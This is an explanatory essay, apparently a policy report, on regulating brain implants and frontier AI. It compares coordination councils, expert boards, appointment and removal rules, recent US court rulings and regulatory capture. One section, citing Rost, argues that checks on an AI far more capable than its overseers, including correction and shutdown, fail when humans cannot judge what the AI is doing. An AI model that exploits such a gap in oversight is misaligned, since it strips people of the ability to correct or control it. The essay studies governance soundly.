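A single body would also mean that a company selling chatbots and implant decoders needed only one sympathetic chair to influence the rules for both. Separate regulators can be influenced too, and a small, poorly funded one may be the easiest to win over, but the company would have to win over several to get the same result.

### A council with some power

Coordination is the cheapest option, but it can easily produce little more than meetings. Britain's regulators for competition, data protection, communications and finance have worked together since 2021 in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. In 2024 the forum began a one-year trial in which a company could get a joint reply to a question that fell under several regulators. Such a service would be useful to the maker of the surgeon's implant. But the replies were informal advice, and the forum can't overrule a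 member or act where no member has the power to.

The Centre for Future Generations proposes a slightly stronger approach for Europe, in which a task force from different Commission departments would test existing laws against new uses of neurotechnology to find where they fail. It also proposes separate EU-level oversight of wellness devices, because it considers full medical rules too heavy for products such as focus headbands. This would create a new responsibility for one gap and leave frontier AI with its own regulators.

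A task force would not be enough to regulate the surgeon's implant. The most promising design is a lead regulator, probably the medical device authority, with a legal duty to send every significant update to the AI and data protection authorities at the same time. They would have a fixed number of days to object, and any of the authorities could suspend an update that fell within its own powers. The data protection authority would then receive the June version with the mood score before the hospital did.

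This would cost far less than a merger, and it suits present conditions, since hardly any of an AI regulator's work today involves brain implants. A single body would make more sense if many implants ran on general AI models, because its medical and AI staff would then spend much of their time on the same products.

Legislators would still have to decide whether a hospital may favor a surgeon with the implant over one who refused it. Without that decision, neither a council nor a single body would have a rule to enforce.

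## Should experts have the final say?

Legislators could decide for themselves whether a hospital may favour surgeons with a brain implant. They could also hand the question to a body of doctors, engineers and AI researchers, and let its answer stand. The argument for handing it over has four steps:

1. Questions about implants and frontier AI are technical.
2. Wrong answers can do grave and lasting harm.
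3. Voters and legislators know too little to answer well.
4. So the people who do know enough should decide.

### The case for expert authority

Democracies already give a lot of power to unelected officials, such as central bankers and the FDA's reviewers. Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, argues that politicians do this mainly because they cannot make promises that last. A company that has built a water network can't move it abroad, so a later government can win votes by forcing its prices below cost. Companies foresee this and don't invest. A promise not to force prices below cost becomes believable when ministers can't easily order the regulator around. A lack of expertise can't be the whole reason politicians give power away, because parliaments write very detailed tax laws and can hire consultants.

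The same reasoning fits implants well. A firm may need ten years to bring one to market, and it wants the safety standard to stay similar over that time. Patients want to know that a minister can't approve a friend's device without proper review. But these are reasons to keep regulators at a distance from elections so that they are steady, which they could be without being wiser than anyone else.

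The philosopher Jason Brennan takes a more radical position in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), defending epistocracy, in which people hold political power according to their knowledge. He argues that a defendant convicted by a jury that ignored the evidence has no duty to accept the verdict, even if it happens to be correct. Such cases lead him to a "competence principle", which holds that it is unjust to take away someone's life, liberty or property, or seriously damage their prospects, through a decision made incompetently or by incompetent or unreasonable people. He applies this to police officers, judges and officials, and to voters, who might have to pass something like a driving test.

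Savchenko, a video-game developer, makes a similar argument about brain implants in *Neuralink and the future of thought control*. He worries about implants that need a subscription, or that are free to people who agree to watch advertisements or vote as they are told. He wants regulation led by people who understand the digital economy but put human welfare before profit, including technologists, lawyers, academics and civil servants. He doesn't propose a particular body, and his article ends with elected representatives in charge, asking such people for help.

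It is hard to see how anyone would test candidates for the right motives. The political scientist Robert Dahl raised this problem about rule by wise guardians in general. He thought guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than any identifiable group has shown, according to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026).

### Questions of fact and questions of value

A neuroscientist's answer is worth more than a senator's on whether an electrode scars the tissue around it, because this is a question of fact. Researchers can implant the electrode in animals, examine the brain under a microscope months later, and check whether the signal fades as the scar thickens. But neuroscientists have no special authority on whether an employer may ask staff to have the electrode, which is a question of value. Some facts bear on it, such as how many people would feel unable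 to refuse, but research can't show whether better surgery is worth that pressure.

AI has the same division. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) separates the technical problem of building chosen rules into a model from the normative problem of choosing them. A company can train a model on a list of principles written by either experts or the public. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help write one. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) reports that their version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility than the company's own. According to Rost, publicly written principles have guided models as effectively as expert-written ones, so letting the public choose the values doesn't have to make a system work worse.

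Most regulatory decisions mix questions of fact with questions of value. Suppose 6 of the 300 patients in an implant trial have a serious bleed or infection. Statisticians can estimate the true rate at 2%, and say that it probably lies between about 0.7% and 4.3%. Whether a 2% risk is acceptable is a value judgement, and the answer may differ for a paralysed man and a healthy surgeon. Even choosing whether to plan for 2% or 4.3% depends on whether it seems worse to withhold a good implant or to approve a bad one.

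The FDA faced such a decision over AMX0035, a drug for ALS. In March 2022 its outside advisers voted 6 to 4 that a 137-patient trial had not shown that the drug worked. In September they considered some further analysis, and the FDA told them they could take into account how serious the disease was and how few treatments existed. They voted 7 to 2 in favour, and the FDA approved the drug. A larger trial then found no benefit, and the maker withdrew the drug in 2024. Neurologists were the right people to judge the trial, but patients have at least as much to say about how much doubt a dying patient should be allowed to accept.

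The political scientist Bruce Gilley proposed in 2017 that a policy's objective qualities should determine whether experts or democratic institutions control it. Ryan examines this idea in *"Technocracy," democracy ... and corruption and trust*. The ALS decision would be hard to classify this way because it needed both experts and democratic institutions. Majone offers a more practical test, under which elected politicians should settle the conflict of values when an agency's decision has serious effects outside its own field, as when an environmental rule eliminates many jobs.

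### Experts can make grave errors too

The danger of a bad decision is a reason to involve competent people and to give someone else the power to stop them. In the 1940s and early 1950s, American doctors cut connections in the frontal lobes of roughly 40,000 people to treat mental illness. Many patients became apathetic or permanently disabled. Egas Moniz, who had introduced the operation, won a Nobel Prize in 1949. Surgeons did not need a regulator's approval, and many patients were in institutions and had little power to refuse.

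Legislators might not have stopped lobotomy either, since they would probably have asked the same doctors for advice. An outside body would have helped only if it had listened to patients and their families as well.

### What can the public know?

Few voters or legislators could explain how a decoder works, but legislators have some choice about how well informed they are. The US Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment, which produced about 750 reports on scientific questions before Congress closed it in 1995.

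A large group can also do better than most of its members. Suppose a million people vote on a question that has a right answer, and 98% of them guess as if tossing a coin. The guessers' votes for each side will usually differ by less than about 2,000, so the 20,000 people who know the answer decide the result. But if 52% of the guessers choose the wrong answer, perhaps because of a misleading advertisement, it leads by 39,200 votes among them and the informed voters lose. Brennan notes that most democratic theorists now doubt that such models describe real elections.

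The political theorist Hélène Landemore makes a better argument, that varied people who discuss a problem can outperform the best individual experts. She relies partly on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. For example, three leading neurosurgeons trying to find out why an implant's signal keeps fading might all suspect scar tissue and get no further. An electrician on the team might think of checking the connector, and a carer might have noticed that the trouble starts when the wheelchair is charging. In the theorem, a group gets stuck only on an answer that no member can improve, so people who get stuck on different answers can beat better problem-solvers who all get stuck on the same one.

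The theorem needs strong assumptions. Everyone must recognise a better answer when someone suggests it, and for every wrong answer, somebody in the pool must be able to improve on it. The pool must also be very large, so the "best" group consists in effect of copies of the single best problem-solver, and the mixed group is almost bound to win. The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised the theorem on this ground in 2014. Real experts differ from each other, and a panel with a neurosurgeon, an engineer and a statistician is already quite varied.

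This makes the theorem a better argument for a varied panel than for a public vote. The theorem doesn't help with the employer's request, because people disagree about what a better answer would be. But the panel should include some people without professional qualifications. For example, only the man with ALS who used a speech implant at home could say whether a sentence on his screen was the one he had meant.

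### Does knowing better give a right to rule?

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about which ones are. In an essay for Cato Unbound (2006), he argues that knowing more does not give them authority over others, and he calls the mistaken inference the "expert/boss fallacy". A nutritionist who knows exactly what someone should eat still has no right to force them to eat it. Patients agree to see a doctor, but as Estlund points out in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, most people have never consented to the government that rules them, so it needs some other justification.

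Brennan replies that he never claimed experts should be bosses, only that incompetent people should not be. That position is easier to defend, but it makes a much weaker case for an expert regulator. It supports requiring members to be qualified and overturning careless decisions, including those made by experts. It does not entitle the members to overrule a legislature that has taken good advice.

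Estlund also thinks that any way of distributing power must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and that no test of competence could meet that standard. Someone who cares most about civil liberties could reasonably object to an exam that fails people for not knowing economics. The people who pass might also share hidden biases that do more harm than their knowledge does good. This worry applies to AI. *Lost in Translation* (2025) observes that AI experts often have a direct interest in whether and how governments regulate it, and often work for or have ties to the major suppliers.

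Mulligan objects that Estlund's standard would rule out democracy too, since reasonable people can object to any system of government. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, argues that the standard does not rule out every form of epistocracy, though he agrees that greater expertise need not bring greater authority. Landa and Pevnick (2019) go further and defend representative democracy as a special kind of epistocracy, because it too lets a few people rule the rest. Voters can dismiss those few, but members of an expert board might be much harder to remove.

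Thomas Christiano, another philosopher, argues that institutions must treat people as equals in ways those people can recognise. A parliament elected by equal vote can meet this standard even when it is wrong about implants. A board may fail it if nobody outside can follow its reasons, even when its answers are right. Christiano would let citizens choose society's aims as equals and give experts more power over the means. His argument is the most useful of these for designing a regulator because it doesn't depend on voters being wise.

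### When experts disagree

Experts have the strongest claim to the final say when they agree. They agree about much of what can go wrong with an implant, but not about how dangerous advanced AI is or when it will arrive. Rost cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median estimate gave machines an even chance of matching or surpassing people across a broad range of tasks by 2047. For the nearly identical question of when machines could do every job, the median was 2116. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. Many forecasters have since moved their dates much earlier.

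Discussion doesn't reliably lead experts to agree. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 80 specialists and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records, and rewarded them for persuading each other. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of argument hardly changed either group's estimates. Both groups also thought AI was unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but it did so in July of that year.

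Suppose a board must decide whether to allow a model that would save 100 lives a year by helping doctors, but could help someone cause a disaster that kills 10,000 people. The model would cause an average of 10 deaths a year if the yearly chance of the disaster is 0.1%, and 500 if it is 5%, so the board should allow it in the first case but not the second. Honest, qualified experts could believe either estimate, so whoever appoints the board would largely determine its decision. How seats are divided therefore matters as much as the members' credentials.

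Although the two groups disagree, either estimate would justify spending a lot to reduce the risk, because even a 0.38% chance of extinction is equivalent, on average, to about 30 million deaths. The experts' estimates are good evidence that the question is serious, but they don't determine how much a society should give up for safety.

### When the experts can't follow the AI

Experts base their claim to authority on knowing more than the public. For frontier AI, whether they understand the model may matter more. Rost considers the extreme case of an AI far more capable than any human institution holding a limited official role, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. He tests the idea against six conditions: legitimacy, accountability, the ability to correct the system or shut it down, protection from arbitrary power, limits on its scope, and resilience if it fails.

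Four of the six conditions fail because of the gap in ability itself. Better institutions might limit the system's scope or avoid relying on a single AI. But Rost thinks the failures of legitimacy and of protection from arbitrary power need new political theory. Citizens can't accept or reject reasons that no human mind could follow, and can't effectively contest a power that far outthinks them. Because the six conditions come largely from democratic theory, an AI ruler was always likely to do badly on them. Rost replies that the test is not rigged, because existing institutions do better on some conditions than on others.

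Most legislators couldn't set interest rates well, but they can still oversee a central bank. They can see whether prices are rising, question the bank's governor and appoint a different one. If one of these checks is weak, the others still work. With an AI far more capable than its overseers, every check depends on their ability to judge what it is doing, so if they can't judge that, all the checks fail.

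None of the regulators proposed so far would put an AI in charge, but Rost extends this point to any governed system whose abilities grow faster than the tools for understanding it. A board of AI experts could demand an explanation from a developer, run tests and impose penalties, but these powers work only if the board can tell when something is wrong. If it can't, its members have little advantage over voters, even though they were supposed to know more.

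How soon this happens is uncertain. Overseers can often check work they could not have done themselves, for example by having a computer verify each step of a mathematical proof. No such check exists for the claim that a model will never help someone build a weapon. Rost also distinguishes systems that people don't yet have the tools to inspect from systems that no human could understand even with perfect tools. If AI stays in the first group, better research could solve part of the problem.

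Regulators will probably use AI to examine AI. Bertsou and colleagues, in a chapter summarised in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), compare decisions led by experts with decisions based on AI. Both are meant to be efficient and based on evidence, but AI can make public decisions harder to understand and question. If regulators used it, the public would have to trust experts who were relying on a model.

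### Experts who decide within limits

Elected bodies can set the aims and limits, and experts can advise or decide within them. This is a middle course between expert rule and a public vote on every technical detail. The futurist David Wood (2026), in *The vital foundation*, writes that "good decision-making should combine democratic legitimacy with relevant competence", but he offers no formula for combining them. In July, his *Design commitments for trustworthy technoprogressive governance* (2026) listed this problem as an open question. His September rewrite requires institutions to make clear who decides what, let people challenge that arrangement, and match it to the kind of question.

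Wood also wants decision-makers to publish both the factual assumptions and the value judgements behind their decisions. He would check experts' claims to competence when they speak outside their field, have not kept up with new findings, or have a strong financial or ideological stake. He argues that powerful technology should stay under human correction however capable it becomes, but that this is not enough if the humans in control answer to nobody. His principles are one person's draft, offered as a starting point, and they leave open how an elected government would overrule its experts.

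Majone argues that overruling expert regulators should be neither too easy nor too difficult. In Germany, the economics minister can allow a merger that the competition authority has blocked, but must first get an opinion from another independent commission. The public can see the interference, so ministers rarely try it. By contrast, governments can change the status of the European Central Bank only by amending a treaty unanimously, with minor exceptions, and Majone thinks this makes the bank somewhat less legitimate.

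British monetary policy is a simple example of the middle position. The government sets an inflation target, and a committee at the Bank of England chooses the interest rate to meet it. The Treasury can give the bank instructions in an emergency, but has never done so. For implants, legislators could decide whether healthy people may have them, whether employers may ask for them, and how much surgical risk is acceptable for each group. Experts would then decide whether a particular device met those conditions. A minister could overrule them, but only after publishing a second opinion and the reasons for overruling them.

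Frontier AI fits this arrangement less well. The FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophe is the kind of limit legislators should set. But nobody can measure a model's chance of causing a catastrophe the way statisticians measure inflation, so experts would be making judgements that other experts dispute. The rules should therefore make it easier for elected officials to delay a release that the experts have approved than to allow one they have blocked, because nobody can recall published weights. A delay could, however, lead to deaths if the model would have helped doctors, so each delay should have a time limit.

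## Who should sit on the body, and who could remove them?

Even if legislators set the limits and experts decide within them, whoever appoints the experts has a lot of influence over what the body decides. Legislators can reduce that influence by requiring certain kinds of members, spreading appointments over time or among several people, and making members hard to dismiss.

### What "balanced" can mean

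People who call for a balanced body may mean different things by "balanced." American commissions usually balance political parties. The FTC, the federal consumer regulator, has five seats, and no more than three commissioners may belong to the same party.

Party membership is easy to check, and it affects who gets appointed. In a 2018 study of hundreds of appointments to such commissions, law professors Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel found that in recent decades, presidents who had to pick someone from the other party mostly appointed commissioners whose views clearly differed from their own. But opinions about AI don't follow party lines closely. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal come from opposite parties and wrote an AI bill together, so a board of five Republicans and four Democrats could agree about every model it reviewed.

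A body can also balance professions, so that neurosurgeons or AI researchers don't decide alone. Regional balance matters most for international bodies, such as the UN's scientific panel on AI, which takes no more than two members from any country. Balance by sex is easy to measure and brings in different experiences of medicine and work.

Balance among groups with different stakes in the outcome is the hardest kind to arrange. The International Labour Organization achieves it by giving 28 seats on its governing body to governments, 14 to employers and 14 to workers. A similar board for implants could have seats for patients, surgeons, manufacturers and insurers. It is much less clear who would represent the people affected by frontier AI, since that is nearly everyone.

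None of these rules addresses the most important disagreement about AI, how likely a catastrophe is. Nine members could come from nine countries and several professions and all think the danger negligible. A quota for worried and unworried experts would be hard to enforce, because candidates can misstate their views or change their minds after appointment. It is easier to have several people with different views make the appointments.

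### Three bodies and their rules

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority licenses fertility clinics and embryo research, and its membership rules are the strictest of the three. Under Schedule 1 of the 1990 act that created it, nobody who is or has ever been a registered doctor can be chair or deputy chair. The same ban applies to people who have worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, or who have been directly involved in funding research on them. People from all these groups together must make up at least a third but fewer than half of the other members.

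The chair is always a lay member, someone who does not work in the field being regulated, and so are most other members. This suits decisions that mix facts with values, because professionals can explain a risk but cannot outvote the lay members on whether it is acceptable. Lay members need not be typical members of the public, however. Richard Harries, a retired bishop, was the authority's interim chair in the 2000s.

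On a body of nine, the British rule would require exactly three professionals, because three is the only whole number between a third and a half of the seven members other than the chair and deputy. If the body covered both implants and AI, one field would get two of those seats and the other would get one.

Members must also normally withdraw from decisions on licences in which they have an interest. If the only neurosurgeon advised an implant maker, the board would have to judge that company's implant without a neurosurgeon. A board of 15 would have five or six professionals, which makes this less likely but meetings longer.

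The health secretary appoints every member for up to three years and can reappoint them. The secretary can remove a member who misses meetings for six months without permission, or who is "unable or unfit" to do the job. These limits protect members from dismissal over a single unwelcome vote, but a member who wants another term still has a reason to please the secretary.

The European Group on Ethics, which issued the September statement on neuro-AI, has looser rules. *Commission Decision (EU) 2021/156* (2021) allows up to 15 members, and The Brussels Times reports 11. The European Commission's president appoints them from people who answer an open call, with help from a selection committee of three. Officials should aim "as far as possible" for expertise, pluralism, and balance by region, gender and field, but the decision sets no numerical targets for these.

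Members of the group can serve up to three terms of up to three years each. Under an amendment, *Decisión (UE) 2024/1997 de la Comisión* (2024), the European Commission pays them 450 euros for a full day and can ask for up to 40 days a year. That comes to at most 18,000 euros a year, so nearly all members need another income. Frischhut (2021) points out that a later president of the Commission could change the group's mandate in any direction.

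A body on AI should copy the group's rule that members who vote against an opinion, or abstain, can attach a signed statement of their reasons. When experts disagree as much as they do about AI, legislators learn more from a 6 to 5 vote with reasons on both sides than from a vague text that all 11 members could accept.

| | UK fertility authority | US Federal Trade Commission | European Group on Ethics |
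|---|---|---|---|
| What does it do? | Licenses clinics and research | Writes rules, investigates and sues | Advises |
| Who appoints members? | The health secretary | The president, with the Senate's consent | The president of the Commission |
| What is balanced? | Professions, by fixed shares | Parties, by a cap of three in five | Fields, regions and gender, as far as possible |
| How long is a term? | Up to three years, renewable | Seven years | Up to three years, for at most three terms |
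| When can a member be dismissed? | For long absence or unfitness | At any time, since June 2026 | For breaching secrecy or no longer contributing effectively |

The FTC reserves no seats for particular professions, although courts have often called it a body of experts. William Humphrey, who joined the commission in 1925, was a former congressman who had lost a race for the Senate. According to Justice Neil Gorsuch, he also had close ties to timber companies that the commission had investigated.

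### Nine seats over nine years

On a board with nine seats and staggered nine-year terms, one seat would fall vacant each year. If the same person filled every vacancy, that person's appointees would hold a five-seat majority by year five and all nine seats by year nine.

Suppose two people, perhaps the head of government and the leader of the opposition, take turns filling seats. The table shows how many seats each has filled.

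| Year | One appointer | Two appointers in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 and 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 and 2 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 and 3 |
| 9 | 9 | 5 and 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 4 and 5 |
| 11 | 9 | 5 and 4 |

The first appointer doesn't have five appointees on the board until year nine and never gets a sixth. In year ten, the second appointer replaces the member who joined in year one and gains the majority, which then changes sides every year. If five votes were enough to decide anything, companies might wait a year for a friendlier board. A two-thirds requirement, or six votes, would mean that every decision needed support from members chosen by each appointer.

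A two-thirds rule also lets four members block a decision, so the law has to state what happens when the board is stuck. A divided board keeps a product off the market if approval needs six votes, but lets it through if refusal does. Requiring six votes for approval is safer for the weights of a frontier model, which nobody can recall once they are released. Delay does more obvious harm with an implant that could restore a paralysed person's speech, so a simple majority may be enough to approve one.

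Shorter terms let a single appointer gain control much sooner. If the nine members served three years each, as on the fertility authority, three seats would fall vacant every year, and one appointer could fill six by the end of the second year. With nine-year terms, a president who fills one seat a year has filled four by the end of a first presidential term and six by the end of the second year of a second term. Early resignations speed this up, unless the original appointer chooses the replacements and they serve only the rest of the old term.

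All of this assumes that members serve their full terms. A president who could dismiss members at will could control the board without waiting five years or making five appointments. With one ally on the board, the president could dismiss the other eight in a day and leave the ally to decide alone.

A quorum rule, which sets how many members must take part before a board can act, would prevent that, but it could also let someone with the power to remove members stop the board from working. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board, which deals with disputes between unions and employers. That left two members, one too few to decide cases, and the board could not rule on any for most of that year.

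### *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Supreme Court has now made dismissal at will the norm for American regulators. Trump nominated Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat, to the FTC in 2018. The Senate confirmed her unanimously, and in 2024 it confirmed her for a second time. In March 2025 Trump dismissed her and Alvaro Bedoya, the commission's other Democrat.

The law at the time allowed a president to remove commissioners only for cause, which for the FTC meant "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump told both commissioners that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse either of any of these faults.

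Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts because of a 1935 decision about the same law. President Roosevelt had dismissed FTC commissioner Humphrey, who opposed his policies. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor* the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the estate, reasoning that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, so the president did not need to control it. Congress then created dozens of agencies with similar protection from dismissal, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

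On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The Constitution gives executive power to one person, the president. In the main opinion, Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials who use that power must answer to the president, and that they don't really do so if the president can't dismiss them. He relied on debates in the first Congress in 1789 and on a 1926 decision about a postmaster in Portland, Oregon.

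The FTC writes rules that have the force of law, decides cases in its own hearings and sues companies in federal court. Roberts counted all of this as executive power. Any agency that could license implants or AI models would almost certainly use such powers too.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by the two other dissenters, replied that the Constitution does not mention dismissal. In her view, it left Congress and the president to decide together how independent an agency should be, as more than a dozen presidents had done by signing laws or running agencies under such arrangements. She also warned that the other safeguards would fail without protection from dismissal. A president could get around a rule on party balance by dismissing every commissioner from the other party, cut seven-year terms short, or leave a commission with only its chair.

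The ruling lets the president dismiss the heads of most independent regulatory agencies at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Trump had already dismissed Democrats from agencies that handle workplace discrimination and dangerous products. Gillian Metzger, a law professor quoted by the ABA Journal, thinks the opinion's language might extend to ordinary federal employees, though other precedents protect them. If it did, a president could dismiss the scientists who test AI models as easily as the officials they advise.

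The ruling closes off the most obvious American design for an expert-led body, a commission with long terms and the power to license. It changes little for the FDA, whose commissioner the president has always been able to fire at will, or for the three AI bills in Congress, none of which would create an independent commission.

The FTC's recent work gives some idea of what closer presidential control looks like. Days after the ruling, the commission published a policy statement on AI, in which it asserted that federal consumer law could override some state AI laws. Branch (2026), in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, describes the statement as closely tracking the administration's own AI plans. The ruling may not have caused this alignment, because Republicans had controlled the commission for more than a year.

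### The case for letting presidents dismiss

Roberts makes a good argument about accountability. He wrote that when officials use power badly, voters should know whom to blame "and whom to fire". Suppose a nine-member board votes 5 to 4 to allow an AI model, and the model then helps someone kill thousands of people. Of the five members who voted yes, the current president appointed two, the previous president two, and the president before that one. Voters would have no obvious person to punish. If the president could have dismissed all nine members, the president would clearly be responsible.

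Roberts also doubted that independent agencies are independent. He quoted a 2001 article in which Elena Kagan, then a professor, argued that agencies shielded from the president tend to come under the influence of Congress instead. Kagan is now a justice and joined the dissent. Members of Congress control an agency's budget and can question its leaders, but no single member answers to the whole country for what the agency does.

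The argument is weaker for decisions that few people notice. Voters choose a president once every four years, based on prices, wars and many other issues, and hardly anyone would change their vote over the safety standard for an electrode. A president in a second term can't run again. The dissenters pointed out that presidents could already influence the FTC in other ways, such as choosing its chair and shaping its budget, and could dismiss a commissioner who did the job badly.

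Gorsuch agreed with the result but warned of a danger on the other side. He wrote that a company out of favour with the White House might survive one agency's investigation, only to face a new rule from a second and a prosecution from a third. Similarly, a president who could dismiss the officials who license AI models could delay a critic's model and quickly approve a donor's, and voters might never learn why one review took longer than another.

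The power to dismiss members at will makes most sense for decisions that are rare, public and very serious, such as suspending a frontier model, and least sense for routine licensing, where companies and patients need the same rules to apply to everyone.

### Does the cap on party seats survive?

Roberts's opinion deals with dismissal and doesn't settle whether Congress may still limit whom a president appoints, for example by allowing no more than three commissioners from one party.

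Defenders of the cap can point out that Congress has always set qualifications for some offices, and that the 1926 decision accepted reasonable ones. A president could answer with Roberts's statement that neither Congress nor the courts may "saddle" a president with people he cannot work with. Roberts was writing about dismissal, but a lawyer could argue that reserving seats for opponents imposes such people on a president at the appointment stage.

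Even if the party cap is lawful, it does little by itself, because it limits how many commissioners can come from one party but doesn't make the president fill the other seats. In June 2026 the FTC had two commissioners, both Republicans, which is within the limit of three. A future law could require a minimum number of members from outside the president's party before the board could act, but a president who wanted to stop the board could then dismiss those members.

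### Why the Federal Reserve is different

On the same day, the Court protected a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, from removal. The Fed has seven governors with staggered 14-year terms, and a president may remove them only "for cause". If nobody left early, one seat would fall vacant every two years, so a president would fill two in one term and four, a bare majority, in two. In August 2025 Trump announced that he was removing one governor, Lisa Cook, whose term runs until 2038, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). He cited unproven allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office.

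The Court ruled 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook* that Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook could stay in office while her case continued. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority found governors' protection from removal without cause constitutional and required the president to give a governor notice and a hearing. Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh formed the majority with the three justices who had dissented in Slaughter's case.

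Roberts treated the Federal Reserve differently because it follows the historical tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced the money supply in the republic's early decades without being under the president's full control. A board for brain implants or AI has no such precedent. Congress could try giving AI oversight to the Federal Reserve itself, but Sotomayor noted that nobody knows whether its governors would still be protected from removal if Congress added new functions.

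The decision also left the meaning of "cause" unclear. Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* quotes the majority saying it "need not fully demarcate the contours" of the word. In any country, for-cause protection is weak if a president can accuse a board member of an old offence and decide alone whether the accusation is true. A sound law would list the grounds for removal, give the member a hearing, and let a court or an independent panel judge the evidence.

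### What American law still allows

Congress can still create a balanced expert body that advises and investigates. Roberts accepted that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work, and he distinguished gathering information from enforcing the law. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission already works this way. The party leaders in each chamber of Congress choose three members each, so each party picks six of the 12. The commission holds hearings and recommends laws, but it can't issue binding orders.

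An advisory board on implants and AI could have more influence if the law required a public reply. If the board recommended suspending a model, for example, the secretary of commerce might have ten days either to suspend it or to publish reasons for refusing. The decision would stay with an official whom the president can dismiss, as the Court requires, and voters would know who had rejected the advice. This design preserves much of what is good in Roberts's argument and keeps the independent experts.

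States have more freedom, because the ruling concerns the president's powers under the federal Constitution. California's privacy agency, which enforces the state's rules on neural data, has a five-member board. The governor appoints two members, and the attorney general and the leaders of the two legislative chambers appoint one each. Each can dismiss only their own appointees, so no single official can replace a majority at once. A federal law could still override the state rules the board enforces.

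Another possibility is private verifiers, which the FRONTIER Act would have the government license. The licence could require a lay chair, fixed terms and protection from dismissal. But calling a body private doesn't always exempt it from the Constitution's rules. Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board as a private non-profit corporation to supervise auditors, and in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down part of its members' protection from dismissal. A verifier that only reports to officials runs less constitutional risk than one that can forbid a release.

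The Court also left open whether members of specialised courts, such as the Tax Court, can keep their protection from removal. Congress might therefore create a tribunal to hear appeals from companies refused a licence, or from patients who think officials approved a device too easily. Its judges could perhaps have long, secure terms even though the officials who grant licences could not.

Any body with real power will also need a detailed law. Gorsuch urged the Court to stop Congress from handing broad lawmaking powers to agencies that the president now controls, and existing doctrine already requires clear authority for extraordinary powers. A short statute telling a board to "keep AI safe" would be easy to challenge in court.

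### Other countries

The British Parliament could give an AI board a lay chair and a cap on professional members, as the fertility authority has, and add longer terms. No written constitution stops it from protecting regulators this way, but it could also remove these protections with an ordinary law. The main threat to a board's independence in Britain is therefore a government with a large majority.

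The European Union protects some regulators much more than others. Its treaties and laws require the national authorities that protect personal data, including neural data, to be fully independent, but the AI Office that supervises frontier models is part of the Commission, and its head is a Commission official. In China, the government and the Communist Party control senior appointments to regulators, and members have no independent protection if the leadership wants to remove them.

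A government can also remove regulators without dismissing them. At the end of 2011, Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner's office with a new authority under someone else, nearly three years before the commissioner's six-year term was due to end. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in April 2014 that this broke EU law, but by then only a few months of the term remained. A law that protects members from dismissal should therefore also let them keep their seats, or move to the new body, when a government reorganises the old one.

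## How do companies capture their regulators?

Regulatory capture usually grows out of ordinary arrangements and rarely involves a bribe. The company understands its product better than the board does, pays part of the staff's wages, and may offer some of them better jobs next year. A secure seat protects a board member from an angry president, but gives much less protection against these influences.

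### Large gains and small losses

The economist George Stigler explained in 1971 why companies tend to get the rules they want. Suppose a rule adds $2 a year to the price of something that 10 million people buy, and four companies share the extra $20 million. Each company gains $5 million a year, so it can sensibly spend several hundred thousand dollars on lawyers to keep the rule. Hardly any customer would give up an afternoon to save $2. The regulator therefore hears from the companies every week but almost never from customers.

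Stigler tested whether interest groups shape regulation by looking at the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and lighter ones where railways carried freight over short distances and so had the most business to lose to trucks. States with better roads also tended to set higher limits, which suggests that pressure from these groups was not the only influence.

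Industries may want regulation because it can keep competitors out. Critics suspected this motive when Altman asked Congress to require AI licences in 2023, since a licence costs a large company relatively little and might stop a small one from starting. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that lawyers, schools, media companies and health care providers could press a central AI regulator to restrict systems that compete with them. A captured AI regulator could therefore be too strict as well as too lenient.

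Stigler's theory works best for decisions that the public doesn't notice, but AI now gets a lot of public attention. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an NBC exit poll at the November midterms, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The rules for testing an electrode's coating will probably never get that much attention. But people with implants are a small group with a lot at stake, so by Stigler's logic they should find it easier to organise than millions of chatbot users.

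### Telling capture from agreement

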